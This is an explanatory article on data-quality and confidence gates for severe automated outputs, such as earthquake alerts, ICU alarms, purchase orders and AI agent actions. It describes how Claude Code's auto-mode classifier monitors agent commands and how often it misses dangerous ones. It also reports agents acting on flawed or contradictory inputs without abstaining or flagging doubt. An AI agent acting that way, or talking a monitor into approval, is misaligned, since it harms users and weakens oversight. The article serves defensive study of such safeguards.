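# Data-quality and confidence gates on severe automated outputs

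## What a gate does and why severe outputs have one

A gate is a rule outside a model that determines what happens to the model's proposed output. The gate can release the output, downgrade it to something milder, hold it for more evidence or human review, or block it. Engineers put gates in front of outputs that do serious harm when they are wrong, such as an emergency alert to a whole region, advice to a regulator to intervene in a market, or a command that deletes a database. A data-quality gate tests the inputs, such as whether they are fresh, complete and consistent. A confidence gate checks a score for how likely the output is to be right against a threshold. Both are meant to reduce false alarms (alerts about a condition that is absent) and over-action (acting, or advising action, more severely than the facts warrant). Both also stop some correct outputs, which can lead to deaths in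 an emergency.

### The path of one false alarm

ShakeAlert is the earthquake early warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. Sensors detect the first, weak waves of an earthquake, software estimates its location and size, and phones sound an alert before the strong shaking arrives. On the morning of December 4, 2025, the system issued an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when no earthquake had occurred.

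The decision began with a proposal from the detection software, which checks its own inputs. According to ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms, the fastest detector, EPIC, declares an earthquake only if at least four stations have triggered, along with 40% of the stations nearby. The other seismic detector, FinDer, needs four neighboring stations. One sensor may break or stand next to a building site, but four should rarely give false readings together. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains how five did. Three stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centers malfunctioned, a fourth had a faulty seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, triggered on local noise. Because the rule counts stations, it counted the communications malfunction three times.

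ShakeAlert's decision module then tests whether the estimated magnitude and shaking are large enough to publish, at the stage where a confidence check would normally come. For Wireless Emergency Alerts, the federal channel that pushes messages to phones, the magnitude must reach 5.0, and the estimate of 5.9 was well above that. The nearest thing to a confidence check is a machine-learning classifier that developers built into a version of EPIC to screen out false triggers. That version had been running in real time since April 2023, according to *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (2024).

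A rule called Alert Pause releases an alert immediately within a radius of 100 km and holds it for five seconds beyond that. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this worked. In May 2023, the first magnitude estimate for an earthquake at Prattville, California, was 6.4. Five seconds later it was 5.5, and the pause had kept a needless emergency alert from Sacramento. In December 2025, the estimate for a reported earthquake in Nevada stayed at 5.9 throughout, so the pause did not correct it. People in the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*.

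The last step is the log entry. Five minutes after the alert, ShakeAlert (2025) produced a summary with an event number, the time of the message, the magnitude estimates and the delivery channel. It lists five stations that contributed to the message and none reporting within 100 km of the epicenter. The zero looks like a warning sign, but it may only mean that the catalog had no location for the earthquake, which never happened. USGS soon canceled the alert. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that it was the "very first time" the system had delivered a "through and through" false alert.

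A gate that waited longer would probably have caught the error, but it would also have left people less time to protect themselves. McGuire and colleagues estimate that people need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on.

### Severity levels

A severity level ranks an output by the harm it does if it is wrong, not by the size of the danger it reports. For instance, Android phones use ShakeAlert data to show a silent "Be Aware" notice in areas with weak predicted shaking and a loud "Take Action" alert in areas where the predicted shaking is moderate or worse. A mistaken notice only makes people glance at their phones, but a mistaken alert sends them under tables. Operators can also connect ShakeAlert messages to equipment that stops trains.

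*DeXposure-Claw* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that watches for credit risk in decentralized finance, has four output levels: Monitor, Investigate, Recommend-Reduce and Contingency. Its gates apply only to the upper two, which makes those the intervention-level outputs. If the data are poor, the system enters a safe mode that still releases the lower two.

Whether an action can be undone often determines whether it must pass a gate. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can read files and edit those inside the user's project without passing the gate, since version control can undo the edits. Shell commands and web requests go to the gate, which Anthropic calls auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades the harm in past sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production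 database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10.

### Why the model's own restraint is not enough

A model can also hold back without a gate, by declining to act or by asking a question. This is called abstention, and recent language models have been unreliable at it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents. In each pair, one version is sound and the other contains a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. An agent scores only if it acts on the sound version and abstains on the other, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models got 59.5% of the pairs right. Models released since then may do better, but the study found that skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at solving tasks, so general progress may not fix the problem. Some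 agents canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when it was too late to abstain.

A gate does not depend on the model's opinion of its own output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a strict version of this, in which a classifier judges each command. The classifier sees the user's messages and the command itself but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The classifier is also a language model, separate from the one whose output it checks, and can make mistakes of its own.

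### Blocked actions, suppressed alarms and failed checks

Blocking an action usually leaves things as they were. When auto mode wrongly blocks a harmless command, the agent gets the reason and typically finds another way with one retry. But suppressing an alarm lets the danger continue without anyone knowing. Some outputs, such as an emergency shutdown, belong to both groups. If the plant really is overheating, blocking the shutdown does the same damage as suppressing the alarm.

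The distinction matters when reading published error rates because "miss" can have opposite meanings. For a gate on alarms, a miss is a real emergency that produces no intervention-level output, while for a gate on actions, it is usually a dangerous action that gets through. The figures for auto mode use the second meaning. Its fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and lets through 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first stage flagged, the gate blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions but lets through 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% represents about nine of only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

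Designers must also decide what happens when the check itself cannot run, such as when a data feed is down or the confidence score never arrives. A gate that fails open releases the output anyway, while one that fails closed stops it. Computer security treats failing open as a flaw. CWE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, attributes this flaw to designers who want to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. That judgment suits a password check but not a fire alarm, because a gate that fails closed would keep the alarm silent during a fire.

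Either choice accepts some harm. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail safe* as a shutdown that protects data, property and life but may let an intruder in, and *fail secure* as one that keeps the system secure but may allow damage. A sensible default therefore depends on which error is worse for a given output, and one system may need both. Auto mode leans towards stopping. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands over to a human, or ends the process if no human is available. In the case of the false earthquake in Nevada, the safeguards were in place but USGS concluded that they "proved insufficient", so the system did not fail open.

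### The arithmetic of rare emergencies

Suppose a detector looks at 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real emergencies. It catches 95% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. That gives 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4.5% of the alarms are real. Even a decent detector gives mostly false alarms here because harmless cases outnumber emergencies by 999 to 1.

If a gate then removes 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones, about 200 false alarms and 90 true ones remain. The share of alarms that are real rises to about 31%, but missed emergencies also rise, from 5 to about 10. This kind of gate can only remove alarms, so it cannot recover the five emergencies the detector missed.

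Written as odds, the calculation separates the contributions of the base rate, the detector and the gate:

odds that an alarm is real = (100 / 99,900) × (0.95 / 0.02) × (0.95 / 0.10) ≈ 0.45

The detector multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 47.5, and the gate multiplies them by another 9.5. The gate therefore raises those odds about as much as a tenfold increase in the number of real emergencies would.

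Hospital alarms have numbers similar to the ungated detector's. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that 72% to 99% of patient-monitor alarms in intensive care are either technically false, for instance because of a signal artifact, or true but of no clinical use. Staff who hear that many alarms grow numb to them and may respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. False alarms can therefore eventually cause missed emergencies too, and this is a large part of the case for gates.

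Warnings of rare events can be more accurate than that. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) counted 95 events at or above the public alert threshold between October 2019 and September 2023. All but one came from real earthquakes, an error rate of about 1%. ShakeAlert's stricter internal definition also counts six of those real earthquakes as false because the system placed them too far from their true location, which raises the rate to about 7%. Over the same period, the system produced no solution for four earthquakes above the threshold, all at the edge of its network.

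### Four measures, read together

Four measures describe what a gate does. The false-intervention rate is the share of intervention targets that did not warrant intervention. The miss rate is the share of real emergencies for which the system issues no intervention-level output. The false-block rate is the share of correct outputs that the gate stops. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system may act without a human, counted here over the detector's 2,093 proposed alarms.

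| | No gate | The gate above | A gate that blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms released | 95 | about 90 | 0 |
| False alarms released | 1,998 | about 200 | 0 |
| False-intervention rate | 95.5% | 69% | undefined (0/0) |
| Miss rate | 5% | about 10% | 100% |
| False-block rate | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Coverage | 100% | 14% | 0% |

The right-hand column is the reason for reporting all four. If a gate blocks every intervention, its false-intervention rate is zero divided by zero, which is easy to mistake for a perfect score. For example, Shu and colleagues report that their data-quality gate cut the rate from 0.510 to 0.000 on badly degraded data, but the same table shows that interventions fell from 57 to none.

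Gates on actions have the same problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested language models as judges of what AI agents may do. At the strictest limit on how many unsafe actions could get through, every judge's threshold blocked everything. At the next limit, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, let through only 1% of unsafe actions but also blocked 78% of harmless ones.

Coverage shows how much work the gate passes on to people. If the gate in the example holds alarms for review instead of deleting them, a human must go through about 1,800 to find the five that are real, and will probably miss some of the five. In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid software testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests, and only 143 rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands.

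ShakeAlert's developers track the share of strongly shaken places that get at least ten seconds of warning and, roughly, the share of alerted places where noticeable shaking then follows. Software that simply alerted a vast area would score well on the first measure but badly on the second, so tracking both guards against one-sided scores. McGuire and colleagues expect a new version to improve warning times in at least one important category without making over-alerting significantly worse.

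## Checking the input data before acting

The false earthquake alert of December 2025 started with bad readings that the detection software accepted. To catch such readings, a data-quality gate can check a record's payload and its metadata. The payload is the record's content, such as a price of $12.40, and the metadata include its date, its version and the system it came from. The gate can detect a negative price from the payload, but it usually needs the metadata to detect an out-of-date one, because a price from four months ago looks the same as one from this morning.

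### Six kinds of check

A freshness check compares the age of a value with a limit. *WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that manage mobile networks. The gate requires t − t_k ≤ δ_k, where t is the present time, t_k is when the system observed value k, and δ_k is the greatest age allowed for that value. A calculated value gets the age of its oldest input. Otherwise, a data rate computed now from a signal reading taken ten minutes ago would appear current.

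A time limit also fails if what was measured changes before the limit expires. A ten-second-old reading from a router may be useless because someone reconfigured the router five seconds ago. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, therefore count changes instead of seconds. Every successful configuration command advances a counter, which makes all earlier readings stale. Their system cannot detect changes that bypass it, so old readings still pass after them. Freshness rules also cannot catch a broken sensor that keeps sending new but wrong values.

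Completeness checks look for required fields and rows. Zhong and Wu (2026), in *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring*, monitor six exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. They calculate what fraction of six critical fields is missing: the opening, high, low and closing prices, the trading volume and the return. Interest rates are optional, so missing rates do not stop the daily output. Counting empty fields does not reveal missing rows. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes an AI agent that joined two tables without an error and lost a year of data. An inner join keeps only the rows that match in both tables, and the remaining rows can look normal. To catch the loss, the gate needs an expected number of years to check against.

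Format and range checks test whether a value has the right type and unit and lies within permitted limits. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a program that read three files of hourly geomagnetic data with no header row. The program used the first row of data as column names, and merging the files then produced a valid-looking table 260 times too large. The program did not crash, but a simple rule caught the problem. Range limits miss errors that stay within the range, and they can also flag correct values. For example, Zhong and Wu's system treats any daily return beyond 15% in either direction as anomalous. That would catch a misplaced decimal point, but also a real market crash, which the system is meant to warn about.

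Agreement checks compare records that describe the same thing, such as two entries for one supplier's price, and fail if they differ by more than a tolerance. The system then needs a way to decide which record to keep. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used fixed rules instead of the usual practice of letting the latest entry overwrite the earlier one. Incorrect overwrites fell by 68% on a question-answering benchmark and 45% on a synthetic one, but the system also decided fewer cases. Two records copied from the same mistaken source will agree, and only an independent source, such as a second sensor, can expose the error.

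An origin check verifies which system produced a record and whether anyone has altered it since. In the gate that Zhang and colleagues built, each record carries the name of the router, the command that produced the reading and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change). They tested the gate on 27 sets of readings whose contents looked satisfactory. Nine came from the wrong router, nine contained a substituted record and nine were stale. A checker that read only the contents accepted all 27, while the gate rejected all 27 and still accepted nine clean sets. In 18 of the rejected cases the network was working, so the gate blocked a correct conclusion because the evidence for it was bad. These count as false blocks, although a new reading from the right router would clear them. Origin checks cannot catch errors from a genuine source, such as the faulty ShakeAlert seismometer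 in Nevada.

The last type of check looks for a shift away from the model's training data. Zhong and Wu measure how far current inputs are from that data, accounting for how the inputs normally vary together. Their score stays at 0 until the distance exceeds the 95th percentile for the training data, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at two and a half times that distance. This detects unfamiliar inputs but not concept drift, in which familiar inputs become associated with different outcomes. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found only two that monitored concept drift.

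A shift in the input data is also hard to interpret. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that it can come from a failed processing job or an ordinary seasonal trend, and that neither its source nor its size shows whether anyone needs to intervene. In emergency systems, a gate that blocks action on unfamiliar inputs may close during the events that matter most, because data from emergencies often look unusual.

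### Hard and soft rules

Under a hard rule, any failed check stops the action. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, refuses a query if any fact behind the answer is stale, even if the evidence for that fact was originally good. Under a soft rule, a failed check only lowers the trust placed in the output. Zhong and Wu's soft rule makes the forecast more pessimistic when the data are poor but never withholds it.

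Hard rules block more actions as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an action needs 20 inputs and each is stale 1% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 are fresh only 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of the time, so a gate that requires every input to be fresh blocks about 18% of actions. A soft rule avoids this, but it can let several passed checks outweigh one serious fault.

Hard rules work best when the condition is exact. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes a gate in the customer-service assistant of Wix, a website-building company. Before the language model chooses a procedure, the gate removes those that cannot run on the customer's account, such as connecting a domain on a free plan. The gate uses the procedures' own stopping conditions, so it cannot remove a procedure that would have worked, as long as both read the same up-to-date account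 data. Over about a month, it removed 59% of 1.75 million message-procedure pairs. In 78 of 1,000 selected conversations replayed without the gate, the model chose a procedure that the gate would have removed. Most data-quality limits are less exact, since a price does not suddenly become wrong on the day it passes a 30-day limit.

The gate in *WirelessOpsAgent* makes a strict rule less disruptive by repairing data where it can. Each value must pass five checks (format, unit, origin, freshness and absence of conflict), but the gate may first convert a unit or recalculate a result from a current source, then check again. Lu and colleagues tested it with three language models on 600 cases each, including 400 where the right decision was to hold back. Before the checks and repairs, the models proposed to act in 86% to 92% of those 400 cases. Afterwards, they acted in none of them, and still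 acted in at least 96% of the 200 cases where acting was right.

The benefit came from several parts of the system. With GPT-5.4-mini, the full system took an unsafe action in 7.8% of cases, mostly because a scoring error marked 39 correct decisions as unsafe. Removing the freshness and conflict checks raised this share to 35.5%, and removing the format and unit checks raised it to 15.7%. Without repair, the share of permissible actions that the system carried out with a complete and safe plan fell from 72.5% to 24.5%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system's unsafe share was 10.3%, compared with 82.2% for the safest alternative.

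These figures probably make the gate look better than it is. The benchmark's answer key follows almost the same ordered rules as the gate, so a near-perfect score shows that the gate applied the rules correctly, but not that they would suit a real network.

### Why a stale value looks normal to a model

A model that receives only "unit price: $12.40" cannot tell that the price expired in the spring. A more capable model couldn't either, because the evidence is not in its input. Adding the date only partly solves the problem.

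Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When an outdated note was the only evidence, the models acted on it 92% to 100% of the time. This is weak evidence against the models, since they had three options and no better clue. A more informative test gave them both the outdated item and the current one. When neither was marked, accuracy was between 37% and 49%. Adding the source and date of each item raised it to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% for the two smaller ones. Removing the outdated item before the models read anything gave all four an accuracy of 95% to 100%.

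A wrong date can also lead a model to rely on outdated information. In one scenario, the calendar correctly showed a meeting in Room B, but an old note, wrongly given a recent date, listed Room A, and the 8-billion-parameter model chose Room A. In the hardest version of the test, it followed the outdated note every time, whereas the smallest model did so 63% of the time. Larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why false dates led them to more errors. All of these models are small by current standards, but *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on 400 scenarios where new information made an old belief invalid, and the best reached only 55.2% accuracy.

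All this favors checking dates outside the model, with a rule that either removes a stale value or stops the action.

### A gate on purchase orders

*SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) measured how much a faulty record adds to the cost of an AI agent's order. The agent orders stock for a single period before it knows the demand, and the best quantity depends on the unit price. Besanson compared the agent's order with the one it placed when given the true price. Both orders faced the same simulated demand, so the difference in cost was due to the fault. An order error counted as material if it added at least 0.5% to the cost.

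A pilot run showed that competence can make an agent more vulnerable to stale prices. An agent with simple instructions barely took the price into account, so stale prices never led it to make a material error, but its orders were poor even on clean data. An agent given the correct ordering policy followed the price almost perfectly and made material errors on 42% of stale prices. Besanson calls the first agent's accidental protection the "incompetence shield".

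In the main experiment, the competent agent turned about 60% of the faults that Besanson classed as visible only in the metadata into material order errors. Besanson then compared four Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose prices span a factor of about 15. The error rate was 60% for the cheapest model and 62% for the most expensive, a difference well within the margin of error. None of the models flagged a data problem, and they expressed doubt no more often when the data were bad, a pattern that *SARC-DQ* calls silent conversion.

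The experiment's design partly explains the flat result. The models received the price without its date, so a better model had no more information to find. A formula using only the false price and the task's cost structure, with no model, predicted the error rates to within 1.5 percentage points on average. The experiment shows that paying for a better model does not make up for missing metadata, but not how well a better model would use the metadata if it had them.

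The gate checks six things: freshness, origin, a single valid master record, agreement between sources, format, and completeness. If a check fails, the gate can block the order, reduce the agent's autonomy, pass the case to a human, or quarantine the bad value and substitute a known-good one. Substitutes come from a separate, version-controlled store. The gate never writes to the original database, so a bad substitution can spoil an order without corrupting the source for everyone else.

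Data that replaces an outdated input needs checking too. *TWS-V* (2026) studied agents that click on things on a screen, where a button may move after the agent looks but before it clicks. When the agent accepted the first fresh position as a replacement, 18 invalid clicks got through. Checking the replacement stopped all 18, but the agent had to locate its targets again 36% more often.

Besanson planted eight types of fault, with 100 faulty cases of each, and compared the gate with a checker that read the payload but had no metadata:

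| Planted fault | Caught by the checker without metadata | Caught by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed data format | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Master record that a newer one has replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction between sources | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate supplier entries with conflicting terms | 0% | 0% |
| Unannounced change of unit | 0% | 0% |
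| Wrong but plausible value | 0% | 0% |

The gate caught every fault that one of its rules covered and none of the others. Besanson predicted that the replaced master record would be visible only in the metadata, but the checker found it because the payload also contained the newer record, which contradicted the old one. Besanson also predicted that the changed format would be visible in the payload, but the checker missed it. Detection depends on which records a checker receives and which rules it applies, so sorting faults into types in advance is unreliable.

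In a separate run at realistic fault rates, the gate detected 62% of the faults and the checker 31%. No method in the comparison blocked a correct order, so the test could not show how many correct orders a stricter gate would block. Judging that is usually the hard part of setting up a gate.

### Better detection without recovered money

Catching twice as many faults made little difference to the losses. The average loss, in the task's currency, was 294 with the gate and 311 with the checker, and the uncertainty ranges (104 to 498 and 120 to 516) overlap almost completely.

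Besanson also measured recovery, defined as:

recovery = (loss without the gate − loss with the gate) / (loss without the gate − loss with perfect data)

A value of 1 means the gate prevented all avoidable losses, and 0 means it prevented none. Besanson set a target of at least 0.80 before the experiment, but the result was −0.04.

Recovery was −0.04 mainly because the gate had no rule for unannounced changes of unit, which were only one of the eight faults but caused 83% of the recoverable loss. When that fault is excluded from the calculation, recovery rises to 0.62. These figures also imply that losses from unit changes were about a sixth higher with the gate than without it, although the gate never touched those records. The difference is probably random variation between runs, so the −0.04 is best read as no recovery rather than as harm.

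The gate did better on out-of-date prices, where the average loss fell from 134 to about zero. But the range for the 134 runs from −32 to 305, so there may not have been much loss to recover. A comparison with random intervention gives better evidence that the gate helps. With the same number of interventions, the gate recovered 27% of the losses and random choice recovered 16%.

All of this assumed intact metadata. When Besanson degraded the metadata, detection on the covered classes of fault fell from 0.83 to 0.67. Detection of out-of-date prices fell most, because a freshness check cannot work without timestamps. The overall drop is what one would expect if one class in six had become undetectable and detection of the others had not changed.

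### What the error bound means

*SARC-DQ* also gives an upper limit on how often bad data lead to a wrong action:

error rate without a gate ≤ ερ

error rate with a gate ≤ ερ(1 − ds)

Invented numbers make the terms easier to follow. Suppose a company places 10,000 orders.

- ε is the probability that an order rests on materially faulty data. If ε = 0.10, that is 1,000 orders.
- ρ is the highest probability that such a fault changes the order materially. If ρ = 0.60, up to 600 orders go wrong without a gate.
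- d is the probability that the gate detects a fault. If d = 0.80, it detects 800 of the 1,000.
- s is the probability that the gate successfully replaces a detected bad value with a good one. If s = 0.90, it repairs 720 of those 800.

That leaves 280 faulty orders, of which at most 60%, or 168, go wrong. The formula gives the same answer: 0.10 × 0.60 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.0168, or 168 of 10,000 orders.

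In the formula, substitution matters as much as detection. A gate that detects every fault but can repair only half of them has the same bound as one that detects half the faults and can repair all of those it detects. A model that follows prices more closely may raise ρ, but it cannot raise d if it never receives the metadata.

However, the bound counts errors without accounting for their cost. Halving the number of wrong orders does little good if the most expensive ones remain, which is roughly what happened in the experiment. A company using the formula would do better to calculate it separately for each type of fault and multiply each result by the typical loss for that type.

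The study is also limited to one purchasing task, faults that Besanson injected deliberately, and models from one vendor. It relies on knowing the true price, which real companies often don't know. An appendix applies the same kinds of check to a second task, deciding which customers qualify for a promotion, and reports full recovery. But that result was calculated without running live models, and it left out the types of fault that had defeated the gate in the first task.

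### Corrupted market data

Zhong and Wu tested a soft rule under similar conditions. Each day, their system issues a green, orange or red alert and estimates a loss threshold for each of the six funds. The next day's return should cross this threshold (a breach) only 5% of the time. The tests covered 4,501 predictions from January 2023 to December 2025.

The system combines its data checks into a quality score Q from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), and combines signs of model trouble into an uncertainty score U. It lowers the threshold by s × (0.75U + 0.50Q), where s is the fund's recent volatility. For example, prices that contradict one another, such as a daily high below the daily low, add 0.35 to Q, which lowers the threshold by about 0.18 percentage points if the fund typically moves 1% a day. The system reports the more pessimistic of the lowered threshold and a simple estimate from the last 63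 trading days.

To test the data checks, Zhong and Wu corrupted about 15% of the inputs by deleting fields, flattening the day's prices or making the prices contradict one another. They ran the system once in full and once with the quality-based actions switched off:

| With corrupted inputs | Full system | Quality-based actions off |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches, all days | 4.24% | 4.44% |
| Breaches, stressed markets | 4.67% | 4.89% |
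| Green alerts | 3,472 | 3,679 |
| Orange alerts | 875 | 668 |
| Red alerts | 154 | 154 |

The actions therefore prevented about nine breaches in 4,501 predictions, about two of them in stressed markets, and turned 207 green alerts orange. Both versions already had breach rates below the 5% target, so fewer breaches mostly means more pessimistic forecasts. A standard measure of forecast quality, which penalizes both too much and too little caution, was practically the same for both versions.

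The number of red alerts did not change because none of the planted faults could trigger one through the quality score alone. The quality state turns yellow when the score exceeds 0.25 and red when it exceeds 0.60. Contradictory prices add 0.35, enough for yellow but not for red. Deleting two to four of the six critical fields adds only 0.10 to 0.20, which normally leaves the state green. Zhong and Wu fixed the weights in advance and did not test alternatives, so different weights might have given a different result.

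This system raises the alert level when data are poor, whereas the gate in *DeXposure-Claw* suppresses severe outputs. Raising the level makes sense if an orange alert is only a prompt to take a look. However, the analyst cannot tell from the color alone whether the market is dangerous or the data feed is broken.

### Faults that no rule covers

Having a second AI model check the evidence may not catch the faults that a gate's rules miss. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 24 sets of readings that each contained a visible fault but passed all of the gate's rules. In some, for example, a later reading contradicted an earlier one, and in others a monitoring summary was labeled as raw output from a device. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, reviewed each set three times and accepted all 24. A short rule-based program caught every fault, but the researchers had written it for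 those particular faults. Larger models might do better than the two tested, but a rule is the safer choice for a fault that engineers already know about.

The change of unit is a good candidate for such a rule, and the gate in *WirelessOpsAgent* already checks units, but that check requires the record to state its unit. In *SARC-DQ*, nothing in the record revealed the change, so the gate would need other evidence, such as the item's price history or a notice from the supplier.

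Many organizations lack much more basic checks. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in six organizations, mostly in banking, finance and e-commerce. Teams in five of the groups tracked missing values in their model inputs. Only two groups mentioned rules for the permitted range of a value, and only one mentioned the freshness of its data tables. The sample is small, but it suggests that few teams run the check with the clearest benefit in *SARC-DQ*.

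Checks also become less reliable over time. Ashkenazi and colleagues list three ways this happens at Wix: a developer changes a procedure but not the matching rule in the gate, the gate reads outdated account data, or a data field changes its meaning. The second is a particular problem for a data-quality gate, which then also needs to check that its own inputs are current.

A check can stop working without anyone noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a component that looked for a registry file in three wrong places, so it ran without its filter for five days. It logged a message, but nobody read it, and the automated tests kept passing because they relied on the same wrong file locations. A simple safeguard is to feed the gate a known bad record regularly and raise an alarm if the record gets through.

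There is little evidence about how well such checks work in real operation. Of the 78 monitoring approaches and tools in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 had no formal evaluation, and only nine had been tested in live production.

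## Confirming with a second source or over time

A broken sensor that keeps sending fresh, plausible but wrong values can pass every check on its own records. To catch it, a gate can compare the sensor with another one, or wait to see whether the alarming signal lasts. In theory, either method removes nearly all false alarms, but in practice much depends on whether the sources fail independently. The usual drawback is missed or late alarms.

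### Agreement and voting

Suppose a detector reads one sensor channel, raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases and misses 5% of real emergencies. A gate adds a second channel with the same error rates and releases an alarm only if both channels report an emergency. If their errors are independent:

false alarms = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

misses = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

Requiring both channels to report an emergency before releasing the alarm cuts false alarms by a factor of 100, but misses nearly double because either channel can block a real alarm. Releasing the alarm when either channel reports an emergency reduces misses to 0.25% but raises false alarms to 1.99%.

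With three channels, the gate can require any two to agree:

false alarms = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

misses = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

In each line, the first term covers the three ways exactly two channels can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. This rule requires a third sensor, but it does better than a single channel on both measures because two correct channels can outvote one that is wrong in either direction.

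### Shared faults

These figures no longer hold if the channels share a weakness. Suppose a tenth of each channel's false alarms, or 0.1% of harmless cases, come from a cause that affects every channel at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply.

| Rule | False alarms, independent faults | False alarms, one-tenth shared | Misses, independent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 5% |
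| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.7% |

Requiring both channels now cuts false alarms by a factor of nine instead of 100, while misses stay almost as high as before. Adding channels doesn't help, because the rate cannot fall below the 0.1% they share. Testing one channel at a time will not reveal the problem, since each still has a false-alarm rate of 1%. ShakeAlert's four-station rule failed in this way in December 2025, when one communications malfunction accounted for three of the stations.

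Hospital heart monitors are another example. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and each pairing of electrodes gives a separate view called a lead. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) shows a false alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Six of the patient's seven leads seemed to show it, but the seventh, the only one that did not use the right-arm electrode, showed a normal heartbeat. The patient was probably right-handed and doing something like brushing their teeth.

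A majority vote of the leads would have confirmed this false alarm by six to one. The breathing signal would not have helped, because the monitor takes it from the same electrodes. It showed an impossible 162 breaths a minute. The blood-pressure sensor inside an artery and the oxygen sensor were useful because they measured something physically different, and both showed a normal pulse.

A second source can also be a second program analyzing the same signal. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that runs two heartbeat detectors on one ECG, one much more sensitive to noise than the other. When their beat counts diverge, the signal is probably noisy. This check needs almost no extra resources, but it cannot detect an artifact that causes the same error in both programs.

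### Waiting for the signal to persist

Under a persistence rule, the gate releases an alarm only if at least k of the last n readings show an emergency. If the errors were independent, a three-of-five rule with the same error rates per reading as before would produce a false alarm in about 0.001% of groups of five readings and miss an emergency about 0.12% of the time. Both rates are lower than with two of three channels, and the rule needs only one sensor.

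Requiring a reading to persist helps filter out brief disturbances, such as a patient turning over. It works less well against lasting faults, because successive readings from one sensor are rarely independent. An electrode that is loose now will probably still be loose a second later, and a stuck sensor passes the test for as long as it is stuck.

Confirmation also takes time. With one reading per second, the third confirming reading arrives about two seconds after the first. Whether that delay matters depends on the emergency, and the choice can be hard, as Drew and colleagues' data show. Hospital treatment guidelines say that ventricular tachycardia needs drugs only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the study found 168 true alarms for this rhythm, and only 12 of the episodes lasted that long. A 30-second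 rule would therefore have silenced 156 alarms for episodes that needed no treatment.

The other 12 alarms were all for cardiac arrests, in six patients. Five of the patients died, three of them with orders not to resuscitate. The rule would have delayed each alarm by 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues call that delay too extreme and favor ten seconds, which would still have removed 85% of the true alarms for this rhythm.

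Delays look more attractive for measurements that change more slowly. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening the delay on blood-oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70% of them. That estimate came from old recordings with no data on patient outcomes, so the team was running a randomized trial of a 20-second delay to collect them.

### Heart alarms in intensive care

The intensive-care studies that follow date from 2008 to 2019, so they describe older monitors. They are still useful because experts labeled thousands of real alarms as true or false.

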